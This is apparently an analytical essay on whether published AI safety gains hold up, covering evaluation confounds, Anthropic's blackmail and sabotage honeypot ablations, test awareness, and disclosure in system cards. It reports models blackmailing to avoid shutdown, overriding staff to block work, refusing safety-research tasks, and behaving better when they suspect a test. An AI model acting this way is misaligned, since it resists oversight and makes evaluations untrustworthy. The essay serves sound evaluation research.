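| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | −37% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| WMDP (lacking biosecurity knowledge) | −88% |

Scores on around half of the tests were closely correlated with capability. A company could report a safety gain on those tests by training a larger model, without doing any new safety work. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, whether or not anyone intends it. Negative correlations can instead hide the effect of safety training. If a more capable model is no more sycophantic than its predecessor, the training may have prevented an increase in sycophancy, but the score shows no gain.

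The problem mainly affects comparisons between products, because both models in a safety ablation usually start from the same base model. Ren and colleagues considered a norm of testing every safety method on a fixed model, but thought people would ignore it once a test became popular. They preferred tests designed to be uncorrelated with capability, and asked the makers of new tests to report the correlation.

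The correlations come from models that are more than two years old. They also show only that capability could explain a gain on a particular test, and safety training might still have caused it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes safety and capability as only partly correlated. It cites a benchmark on which agents with safety fine-tuning were much less vulnerable to prompt injections than agents of similar ability that relied on prompts alone. This is evidence that targeted training has its own effect, although the review did not repeat the experiment.

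### The parallel with reasoning gains

The closest parallel comes from research on capabilities. In early 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning had made small language models much better at mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested many of the resulting models on the same software and hardware, using the sampling settings that suited each model best. The popular test AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They therefore ran it with ten random seeds to sample answers.

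Several published gains disappeared on reanalysis. The reported gains for Open-RS, a family of models trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, were 10 to 15 points on some tests. In the reanalysis, the DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which was not a significant improvement. Two other methods improved scores on the 2024 questions but not significantly on the 2025 questions, which suggests overfitting to familiar tests.

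Other gains survived. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0% on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the starting model. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains on several tests when applied to base models, and fine-tuning on worked reasoning from stronger models gave consistent improvements across tests. Whether a gain survived therefore depended heavily on the method and the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested finished models and did not repeat the training, so even the gains that survived are stronger evidence about those models than about the methods.

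Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a different criticism of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They argued that most had measured the starting model badly, for example by using unsuitable sampling settings or misreading answers in an unexpected format. If the starting score is too low, the gain from training looks larger than it is. One of the papers reported that rewarding a model at random improved its score on a set of 500 maths problems by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same starting model at 64.3%, which would leave a gain of about 6 points.

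That subtraction has a flaw, which a reader pointed out in the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, the version of the analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The 64.3% comes from the better test and the 70% from the original one. If the better test also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the whole gain would remain. In the terms of the crossed comparison, one cell was empty:

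| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 64.3% |
| After random rewards | About 70% | Unknown |

The critics agreed that re-testing every model would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader suggested the weaker conclusion that the papers "provide insufficient evidence to be confident in their conclusions", which seems right.

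Random rewards may also improve scores for a reason unrelated to the test. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, drifted towards whichever action the model already favoured, while a standard alternative did not. If the answer a model is already most likely to give is usually right, an algorithm that makes that answer more likely will raise the model's score even when the rewards carry no information. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link the conflicting results to how well the model already suited the task. On these accounts, the gain is real for some models, but the reward did not teach them to reason.

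These results don't show how often safety claims fail. Safety tests usually have far more than 30 items, so their scores are less affected by noise from small samples. But they rely more on judges, which make errors that a maths test with fixed answers mostly avoids. The lesson about baselines carries over most directly. A safety paper can exaggerate its gain by testing the untreated model with a poor prompt or an unsuitable judge, and readers may miss this because they tend to look harder at the new method's score.

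### Why the failure rate is unknown

Researchers seldom choose claims for reanalysis at random. Chandak and colleagues chose popular papers, some of which had attracted attention because their results were so surprising. Published reanalyses can therefore overstate how often safety gains are false. Suppose 20% of published gains are false, and reanalysts are four times as likely to pick a given false claim as a given true one. Half of the claims they test will then fail. If they publish every failure but only half of the confirmations, two-thirds of the published reanalyses will report a failure, although four-fifths of the original claims were true.

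Selection can also work in the other direction, making the re-tested safeguards more reliable than the rest. Outsiders can re-test a safeguard only if its developers release the model, and developers who do so may be more careful than those who don't. Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR partly because both papers stated clearly what would count as failure. Vaguer claims are harder to refute and may be less reliable.

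A single successful attack can disprove a claim that no attack of a certain kind will work, which is partly why researchers have so often overturned published defences against adversarial prompts. Ordinary safety ablations make claims about averages, so the failure rate for defences would probably overestimate theirs.

Claims that a safeguard is weak are easier to confirm for the same reason. TAR's developers reported that LoRA defeated it, and Qi and colleagues found the same. Several groups have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for the early stages of training but found that safety often recovered later. Only the smallest of their four models was more harmful on average at the end. Among claims of improvement, SafeLoRA's has held up in part, and TAR's has held up in the narrower form its developers now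 give it.

The closest thing to a failure rate for published machine learning gains comes from a field neighbouring AI safety. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2024 review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of physics equations faster than standard methods. Sixty of the papers understated how well the standard methods perform. Because the review counted weak comparisons, some of those 60 claims might still hold under a fair one.

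Psychology offers a better model than hand-picked reanalyses, which can't show how far to trust a typical published result. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe how the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials and large samples. In 2015, it reported that only 36% of the repeats had found a significant effect in the same direction, and that the effects were on average half as large as the originals. A project of this kind gives readers an estimate of how far to trust a typical result, although it doesn't show which individual studies were wrong, because a repeat can fail by chance.

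A similar project for AI safety could list every paper from the past two years that claimed a change in training lowered an unsafe rate, and draw 50 at random. An independent team would first repeat each paper's original measurement, then test both models on fresh items with a second judge, and finally retrain both models with several new random seeds. The stage at which a gain disappeared would help to show why. A sample of 50 claims would give the failure rate to within about 14 percentage points.

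The hardest part would be getting the models. A project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed to repeat only 50 of the experiments. None of the original papers included a protocol complete enough to work from. In AI safety, outsiders would be unable to test most of the claims that companies make about their own products. If 15 of the 50 sampled claims were untestable and 10 of the other 35 failed, the true failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

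## One set of training ablations examined in detail

Outsiders can't retrain Claude, so they can't replicate Anthropic's safety ablations. They can check how Anthropic built each comparison. *Teaching Claude Why* is a good report to read this way because it contains several ablations and a result that counts against one of its methods.

### A test with the ethical options closed off

The work began with a failure in the Claude 4 models. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from many developers as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the agent can use to blackmail him. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the scenarios deliberately left models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical means when they had any. A high blackmail rate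 on this test therefore doesn't mean that a model often blackmails people in ordinary use.

Kutasov and colleagues use three tests of this kind, which they call honeypots. The agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Their main measure is the misalignment rate averaged over the three.

The rate of misbehavior depends on small details of the scenario. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude".

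The scoring code can also miss the behaviour. *Prism automating science of evals research* describes how minor changes to GPT-4.1's prompt led it to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking an ally to do it. The original test's scorers counted blackmail only if the model mentioned its leverage in an email to the victim. With those scorers, training that made blackmail less direct would appear to make it rarer.

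### Examples that refuse and examples that explain

Anthropic first tried training on near copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers collected responses and used a judge to remove any in which the AI acted unethically. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered its misalignment rate from 22% to only 15%.

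They then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses, telling the model to think carefully about its role, be open about what it was doing, and stay within the rules. They deleted the instructions before training, so Sonnet 4 learned from the responses alone. These responses discussed ethics more often, and the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3%. A larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. (In a shorter version of the report, Kutasov and colleagues say that they got the 3% by rewriting the responses, which is a different procedure.)

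Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when they show good reasons as well as good behaviour. The comparison between 15% and 3% is the best-controlled evidence for this, because the starting model, the kind of scenario and the test were the same. The datasets could still have differed in size, so the researchers repeated some measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts. The results were similar, so size doesn't explain the gap.

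However, the filtering may have introduced another difference between the datasets. Suppose a model takes the bait in 30 of 100 scenarios without the added instructions, and in only five of those 30 with them. The filter then keeps 70 scenarios for the first dataset and 95 for the second. The model would otherwise fail the 25 extra scenarios, so examples of good behaviour in them may be especially useful. Some of the improvement could therefore come from harder scenarios rather than better reasoning. Training only on scenarios that passed both filters would remove this difference, but cutting both datasets to the same size would not.

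The 3% is also the best result from several attempts. The appendix lists seven instructions that encourage honesty, openness or similar qualities, and an eighth that tells the model to stop at nothing. If the seven were equally good and rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would look about 5 points better than the average by luck. This is much smaller than the 12-point gap, but training again with the same instruction might well give a rate above 3%.

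### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

The most surprising result comes from a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In a sample transcript, a user who claims to run cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse.

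Training Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training it on the test-like data. Kutasov and colleagues call the advice data 28 times as efficient. That figure fits only the comparison with the 85-million-token set, so both datasets must have produced a rate of about 1%. They also credit the last step of their procedure with a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which gives the same rate. According to the report's introduction, the advice data reduced the rate "to zero", which slightly overstates the result.

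In that last step, Claude rewrites its responses. Sonnet 4 started at 22%, so the advice data did very little without this step. The unrewritten responses already came from a model with added instructions to follow the constitution, Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Added instructions had been enough to make the test-like data effective, and it is unclear why they weren't enough here.

The prompt-polishing step may still help, even though the rate without it was only 2%. The rates with and without the step are both so near zero that the test can't distinguish a good dataset from a slightly better one. A harder test might show a difference.

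The advice data looks very different from the test but is related to it. According to the appendix, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then wrote scenarios around principles relevant to that problem. The result is good evidence that a lesson can carry over from conversations to actions, but weaker evidence that it carries over to unrelated kinds of misbehaviour.

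### Documents and stories

In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on machine-written documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. The comparison model received only the chat transcripts. With a large collection that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The appendix reports a drop from over 60% to 25% for a collection of more than 300 million tokens.

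Few of these texts resemble the test, and many of the stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, so it is unlikely that the model simply memorised the right answer. But the comparison model skipped the document stage, so the two models also differ in how much text they were trained on. Training a third model on the same amount of neutral text would show how much of the drop comes from the content. Kutasov and colleagues compared types of document and found that imitations of ordinary internet text worked best. They remain unsure whether the stories need to show psychologically healthy characters, as many of theirs do, or whether any story about a kind AI would help.

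They also report that blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The smaller collections were not random subsets of the larger ones and had a slightly different mix of documents, so the trend combines the effects of quantity and content. The researchers acknowledge this and expect the difference in mix to have too small an effect to notice. Drawing the smaller collections at random from the largest would have removed this doubt.

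In a further experiment, on reinforcement learning, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to practice tasks built around harmful requests, leaving the user's message unchanged. The introduction says that this "substantially reduced" misalignment and attributes the reduction to the tools, while the results section describes "a small but significant improvement" in how fast the model improved. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

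### How many times each variant was trained

The report mentions error bars but doesn't say which sources of variation they cover, and neither the captions nor the appendix gives the number of training runs per variant. Even if each variant was trained only once, the large effects probably come from the method rather than from variation between runs. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the 12-point gap between refusals and reasoned refusals would support a claim about the method if the standard deviation between runs is below about 4.3 points. For the 18-point effect of rewriting the advice, the limit is about 6.4 points.

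The check with 8,000 transcripts is also a partial replication, because each smaller dataset required training a new model and the results were similar. It doesn't replace repeated runs on the same data, because Kutasov and colleagues checked only some of the variants and don't say how similar the results were.

### Progress on the test and none on the audit

All these experiments use the honeypots as the main test, but a training method could lower the honeypot rate without making the model safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran Anthropic's automated alignment audit, a broad test that the company adapted to make Petri, on some of their models. They compared Sonnet 4 with the model trained on advice and with two models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

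The test-like training nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots but did not reduce it on the audit. The advice-trained model had the best overall score. The drop from 22% to 3% is still a training effect, since the starting model and the test stayed the same, but it is limited to one score and is not a general gain in safety. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

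An audit can also miss a real improvement. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* explains that the audit averages each score over all scenarios, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question, so a change in a rare behaviour may barely affect the score. In this case the audit did detect an improvement in the advice-trained model, but the advice data may have had an advantage because it consists of conversations, as do many of the audit's scenarios.

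All four models were tested with the same older version of the audit, so its age doesn't affect the comparison between them. But Anthropic keeps revising the audit, for example by filtering out unrealistic scenarios, so these scores aren't comparable with those in later system cards. The older version may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic has since learned to look for.

The audit is closer to a held-out evaluation than the honeypots are, because the researchers used the honeypot rate to choose among many versions of their datasets. A dataset chosen this way may suit those three honeypots better than other tests, even though the advice data, documents and stories contain no honeypots. Anthropic pretrained both Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 before it published the blackmail scenarios, so neither model could have read about them in pretraining.

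### Why 96%, 65% and 22% are not a trend

Read quickly, the report seems to describe blackmail falling from 96% to 65%, then to 22%, and finally to zero. These figures come from different models and measures:

| Rate | Model | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Claude Opus 4, as released | Highest blackmail rate |
| 65% | Experimental model given only chat training | Blackmail |
| 22% | Claude Sonnet 4, as released | Average of three honeypot tests |
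| 0% | Claude Haiku 4.5 and later releases | Blackmail |

Changing the measure alone can produce differences of this size. Sonnet 4 averages 22% in the ablations. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the same model misbehaved on about 11% of 100 machine-written honeypots and on over 40% of 50 research sabotage prompts. Treating the 40% as a score from before training and the 11% as a score from after it would make misbehavior appear to fall by about three-quarters, even though the model had no additional training.

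Only rates from the same experiment are comparable, such as 22%, 15% and 3% for versions of Sonnet 4, or 65% and 19% for the models trained with and without documents.

The fall across released models is real, but it can't be credited to any one method because Anthropic changed much else in its training over the same period. Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, is also much smaller than Opus 4.

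Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also had the advantage of being the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice in about 52,000 prompts, but the ablations suggest that such a score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in those situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The perfect scores of Opus 4.5 and its successors are better evidence, because Anthropic never trained those models on near copies of the test.

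Kutasov and colleagues define the later perfect score as never engaging in blackmail. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the test also covered attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic reported an "almost perfect" rate of good behaviour with a handful of bad cases, and withheld the full results because it did not trust them. Both statements can be true if the bad cases came from the scenarios that didn't involve blackmail.

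A model can score perfectly on one set of scenarios and still misbehave in new ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that planned to remove a model's ability to report on itself. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. Both models told the team what they had done, which makes their behavior much less serious than covert sabotage, but they still overrode the people in charge.

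Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. With 20 runs, the 95% intervals are roughly 22% to 61% for Opus 4.5 and 43% to 82% for Opus 4.6. They also developed the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5, which could raise that model's rate. They didn't test Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, so the results can't show whether the new training helped in this situation.

Outside testers reported less concerning results in a related setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the work. Refusals leave the research undone, although researchers can see that the model has refused.

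### Whether the model recognised the test

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. This matters when comparing releases because newer models voice the suspicion more often. In trials by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 voiced it unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's set of 100 machine-written honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 voiced it over 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

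To measure how much this mattered, Anthropic's researchers identified 14 patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed related to fiction, fakery or testing, and suppressed them one at a time. The rate of misbehaviour was between zero and 5% for most patterns and rose to 8% or 9% at worst. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

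On this set, awareness could explain most of the improvement over Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts. With only 100 prompts, the difference between 9% and 11% is not statistically significant, although the 9% is the worst of 14 attempts. The result is clearer on the 50 research sabotage prompts, where Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion every time. Suppression raised its misbehaviour from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40%. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains "a portion, but not all" of the improvement.

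Awareness has continued to rise since then. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses it significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

The same explanation could apply to the ablations. Training on thousands of near copies of a test might teach a model to recognise the test, which would lower the honeypot rate and leave the audit unchanged, the pattern Kutasov and colleagues found. Suppressing test awareness in both the test-like model and the advice-trained model would show whether their low rates have different causes. In the one sample of the advice-trained model's reasoning in the appendix, the model weighs five options and accepts the shutdown because the company decided on it legitimately. The model never mentions that the situation might be a test, but a single transcript chosen as an illustration is weak evidence.

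## What reports disclose about changed evaluations and what they should

Readers can find the weak points in *Teaching Claude Why* because Anthropic explained how it built each dataset. Companies publish most safety scores in system cards, which cover dozens of tests and often spend only a few sentences on each. When a test changes between two cards, those sentences may be the only information outsiders have about the change. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all disclosed some changes to their tests, but readers could not always work out how the changes affected the scores.

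### OpenAI's general warning and its specific notes

In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that Production Benchmarks scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time". OpenAI re-runs the previous model on these benchmarks, so readers can compare the two releases without an earlier card.

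Tracking a single model over time is harder. The May 2026 card reports scores for GPT-5.5 Instant as launched, while the August card reports scores for its June update. If the scores differ, the cause could be the update or a change in the policy, the judge or the prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say which of these changed.

The May card describes its changes more precisely. OpenAI merged the "hate" and "harassment" categories into one test because they overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore". It describes the renaming as "a naming change, not a change in the underlying evaluation". Readers can therefore compare old violence scores with new gore scores, but can't compare old hate scores with those from the merged test. Averaging the old hate and harassment scores wouldn't make them comparable either, because OpenAI removed the overlap between the categories.

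The same card shows how to report a change in scoring. HealthBench tests how well and how safely a model answers health questions, and it tends to reward long answers. OpenAI began adjusting the scores for length, updated the test code, and recomputed the scores of three earlier models. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9. After it, both scored 49.6, so the apparent decline came from GPT-5.3 Instant's shorter answers. Readers can redo the calculation because OpenAI gives both sets of scores, the average answer lengths and the penalty (2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, with a matching bonus for shorter answers).

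### Differences without rates in Google's cards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives its automated safety results only as differences from Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the main text test, the new model did worse by 1.17 percentage points. The rate of policy violations could have more than doubled, from 1% to 2.17%, or risen from 30% to 31.17%, which would hardly matter. Google considers the two models similar overall, but the report doesn't give margins of error or the number of prompts.

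Google adds that it computed the results with improved evaluations, so they are "not directly comparable" with those in previous cards. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has the same sentence, and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* has a similar footnote about capability tests. Readers can't tell from a notice repeated in card after card whether a particular test changed between two releases. They also can't add up the published differences. If one release improves by 2 points on one version of a test, and the next improves by 2 points on another version, the total improvement on either version could be more or less than 4 points.

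Google's staff also reviewed flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about how Gemini 3.7 Flash behaves. But Google doesn't mention reviewing the older model's answers in the same way, and removing false positives from only one model's results would bias the comparison.

### Renamed and regraded tests at xAI

xAI has kept one set of harmful requests through several releases, which should make comparison easy. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model's "answer rate" on this set was 5% or 7%, depending on the mode. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the "violation rate" was 0%. The new name is probably cosmetic, since xAI also calls the figure a "response rate to harmful queries". But a violation could also be something narrower than an answer, and xAI doesn't explain the change or name the judge.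 One sentence like OpenAI's note about gore would have settled the question.

A change to MASK, the honesty test xAI uses, had a much larger effect on how its scores look. MASK pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts the one it gives to a neutral prompt. In April 2026, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20. By August, it had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports a rate of 1.9%.

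A reader comparing the April and August cards would conclude that dishonesty had fallen by more than 90%. But the August card also gives a rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 on the regraded test, so dishonesty nearly tripled between those two releases. xAI doesn't give the number of questions, so it is unclear whether that rise is more than chance. It would be statistically significant with 1,000 independent answers from each model, but not with 300.

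xAI's jailbreak results raise a different problem. Grok 4.5 gave disallowed help in 0.73% of the standard attacks and Grok 4.6 in 0.04%. xAI describes the attacks as a "continuously updated set", but doesn't say whether it re-ran Grok 4.5 on the current version. It also tested Grok 4.6 with its production safeguards on, which can include filters outside the model. A better filter could lower the rate without any change in training. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without such safeguards, which makes them more useful for judging training, though less representative of what users meet.

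Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected its results on four tests, including MASK and self-harm. The changelog lists the tests but omits the old values, so a reader who didn't save the first version can't see how large the errors were.

### Anthropic's growing audit

Anthropic's automated audit, which works much like Petri, has also changed size between releases. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports that the audit of Claude Mythos Preview used about 1,150 handwritten scenarios to produce about 2,300 sessions. Another of Anthropic's cards describes about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions.

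Because the audit averages over its scenarios, nearly doubling their number can move a score even if the model stays the same. As with Petri, Anthropic advises readers to use the scores to compare models. It also names the models that run the scenarios and judge the results, so a reader of two cards can at least see whether these models changed. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful ran the scenarios on Claude Opus 4.8.

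The most recent comparisons follow this advice. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour, and an outside review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, ranks it slightly below Opus 5 but above Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Such a ranking is valid only if all four models were tested with the same version of the audit. Even then, a different mix of scenarios could change the order of models with similar scores.

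### A reworded risk threshold

A developer can also change the standard against which it judges a score. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold, called CB-2, for models that could help people develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reworded it shortly before releasing Opus 4.8, and Anthropic printed the two versions side by side in that model's card:

| | Old wording | New wording |
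|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Example of who it helps | Moderately resourced teams with expert support | Well-resourced teams, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Potential harm | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic says the new wording clarifies what it always intended. It believes its earlier arguments that a model didn't cross the old threshold would also show that the model doesn't cross the new one.

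An outside critique of the card disagrees, arguing that the revision made the threshold harder to reach because replacing an expert is harder than helping one. On this view, a finding that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold doesn't show that it falls short of the old one. This is a fair point about the first row of the table, but the change in the last row makes the threshold easier to reach, because the new wording covers weapons that would do less damage than the old wording required. A model could therefore, in principle, cross either threshold without crossing the other.

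Anthropic's stated reason deals with earlier models under the new wording, but the critique is about the new model under the old wording. Anthropic does provide indirect evidence on this, concluding that Opus 4.8 is no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had assessed under the old policy. Opus 4.8 did score higher than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, though Anthropic gives these little weight. Opus 4.8 seems unlikely to cross the old threshold, but a developer could remove the doubt by judging the first model after any rewording under both the old and new wording.

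### What existing standards require

The best-known reporting standards cover uncertainty more than changed tests. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist with each paper. They state whether they give error bars or significance tests for their main experiments, how they calculated them, and which sources of variation they cover. A proper answer about sources of variation would show whether an error bar reflects differences between test items or between repeated training runs, which *Teaching Claude Why* leaves unclear. Authors also state whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments needed, which can hint at abandoned attempts. But they may answer "no" and explain why, so the checklist doesn't require anyone to repeat a training run. It also has no question about whether the test changed between two measurements.

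In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It advises evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in their results, share details of how they ran the test, and qualify the claims they make from it. If a developer shared these details in two successive cards, readers could compare them to spot a new prompt or setting.

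The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating comparisons between models. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists adequate sample sizes and repeated tests under varied conditions among the marks of a rigorous evaluation, but it doesn't set a number of runs. It also lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a particular severe risk. To do so, the developer must foresee no materially different way the harm could occur and know of no difference between the models that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks of dangerous abilities. A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk.

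This makes it important to give both models the same test. Suppose the reference model scored 40% on a set of virology questions, and the developer then replaced some questions with harder ones. A new model might score 38% on the revised set when it would have scored 46% on the original. Comparing 38% with 40% would make a more dangerous model look slightly safer, and it might not get an outside evaluation as a result.

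Small benchmarks are also a problem. If two models each answer 200 questions and score about 40%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is nearly 10 points, far too wide for an equivalence test to show that the difference is negligible.

### The costs of disclosure and some middle courses

Outsiders have criticised developers for publishing too little. Google released a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Without details of the tests, readers can't confirm a claimed gain or find mistakes in it.

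Fuller disclosure takes time, however, and makes reports longer. The Opus 4.8 card already runs to more than 240 pages, and a reader can easily miss one sentence about a changed judge. Re-running old models also uses staff time and computing power shortly before a release, when both are scarce. A short list of changes since the last card would take much less work and would probably help readers more than another chapter of results.

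Developers have better reasons to withhold some details of an evaluation than others. Published test items can end up in training data, and a working set of jailbreaks is useful to attackers. A judge's full prompt shows anyone training a model which phrases will earn a good score. These reasons don't apply to disclosing the number of items, the number that both models answered, or whether the judge changed.

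A developer can show that a secret test stayed the same by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character would almost certainly change the code, so matching codes in two cards mean that the items were identical. A hash doesn't show that the items are any good, and it covers the judge and the settings only if the developer includes them in the file.

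An auditor with confidential access to the old and new models and both versions of the test could run the whole crossed comparison and publish the four rates without revealing any items. The auditor could also read the transcripts that the developer excluded, and have people label answers from both models to check the judge. The EU code has a similar arrangement, in which developers send a detailed report to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, and can publish a summary with sensitive material removed.

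Some developers already give outsiders access, but usually to look for dangerous behaviour rather than to check a comparison. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20 but reported most of its own results for the final version. Testing an early version helps find problems in time to fix them, but if training continues after the tests, the outside results are for a different model from the one released.

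Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, but the developer often chooses the auditor and may influence what gets published. The auditor's report is more convincing if it states which models, test items and transcripts the auditor could see, and whether the developer could remove findings.

### A disclosure table for a safety ablation

A developer could supply everything in this table in a page or two without revealing any test items. A missing entry limits what a reader can conclude from a claim, though the claim may still be true.

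| Item | Why it matters | What to infer if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference in training between the two models | Other changes could have caused the gain | The result compares two models and may not isolate the method |
| Changes to the items, prompts, judge, environment and scoring | Any of them can move the score | Scores from different reports aren't comparable |
| Both models' rates on a common set | It keeps the choice of items from creating a gain | The gain could come entirely from the test |
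| Actual rates, not only the difference | One point can be a large or a trivial change | The relative size of the gain is unknown |
| Number of training runs per variant | Models trained the same way can differ | Assume one run, which is weak support for a claim about the method |
| Number of items and answers, and what the error bars cover | Small tests give noisy scores | A small gain may be chance |
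| The judge's error rates on each model's answers | Training can change style and mislead the judge | Part of the gain may be a change in style |
| Whether outside filters were on | Filters can block harm that the model would have done | The gain may belong to the filter |
| Exclusions and corrections, with the scores before and after | Removing trials or fixing faults can create a gain | The size and direction of the effect are unknown |
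| Other variants, tests and judges tried | The best of many attempts looks better than it is | The reported gain may be a lucky pick |
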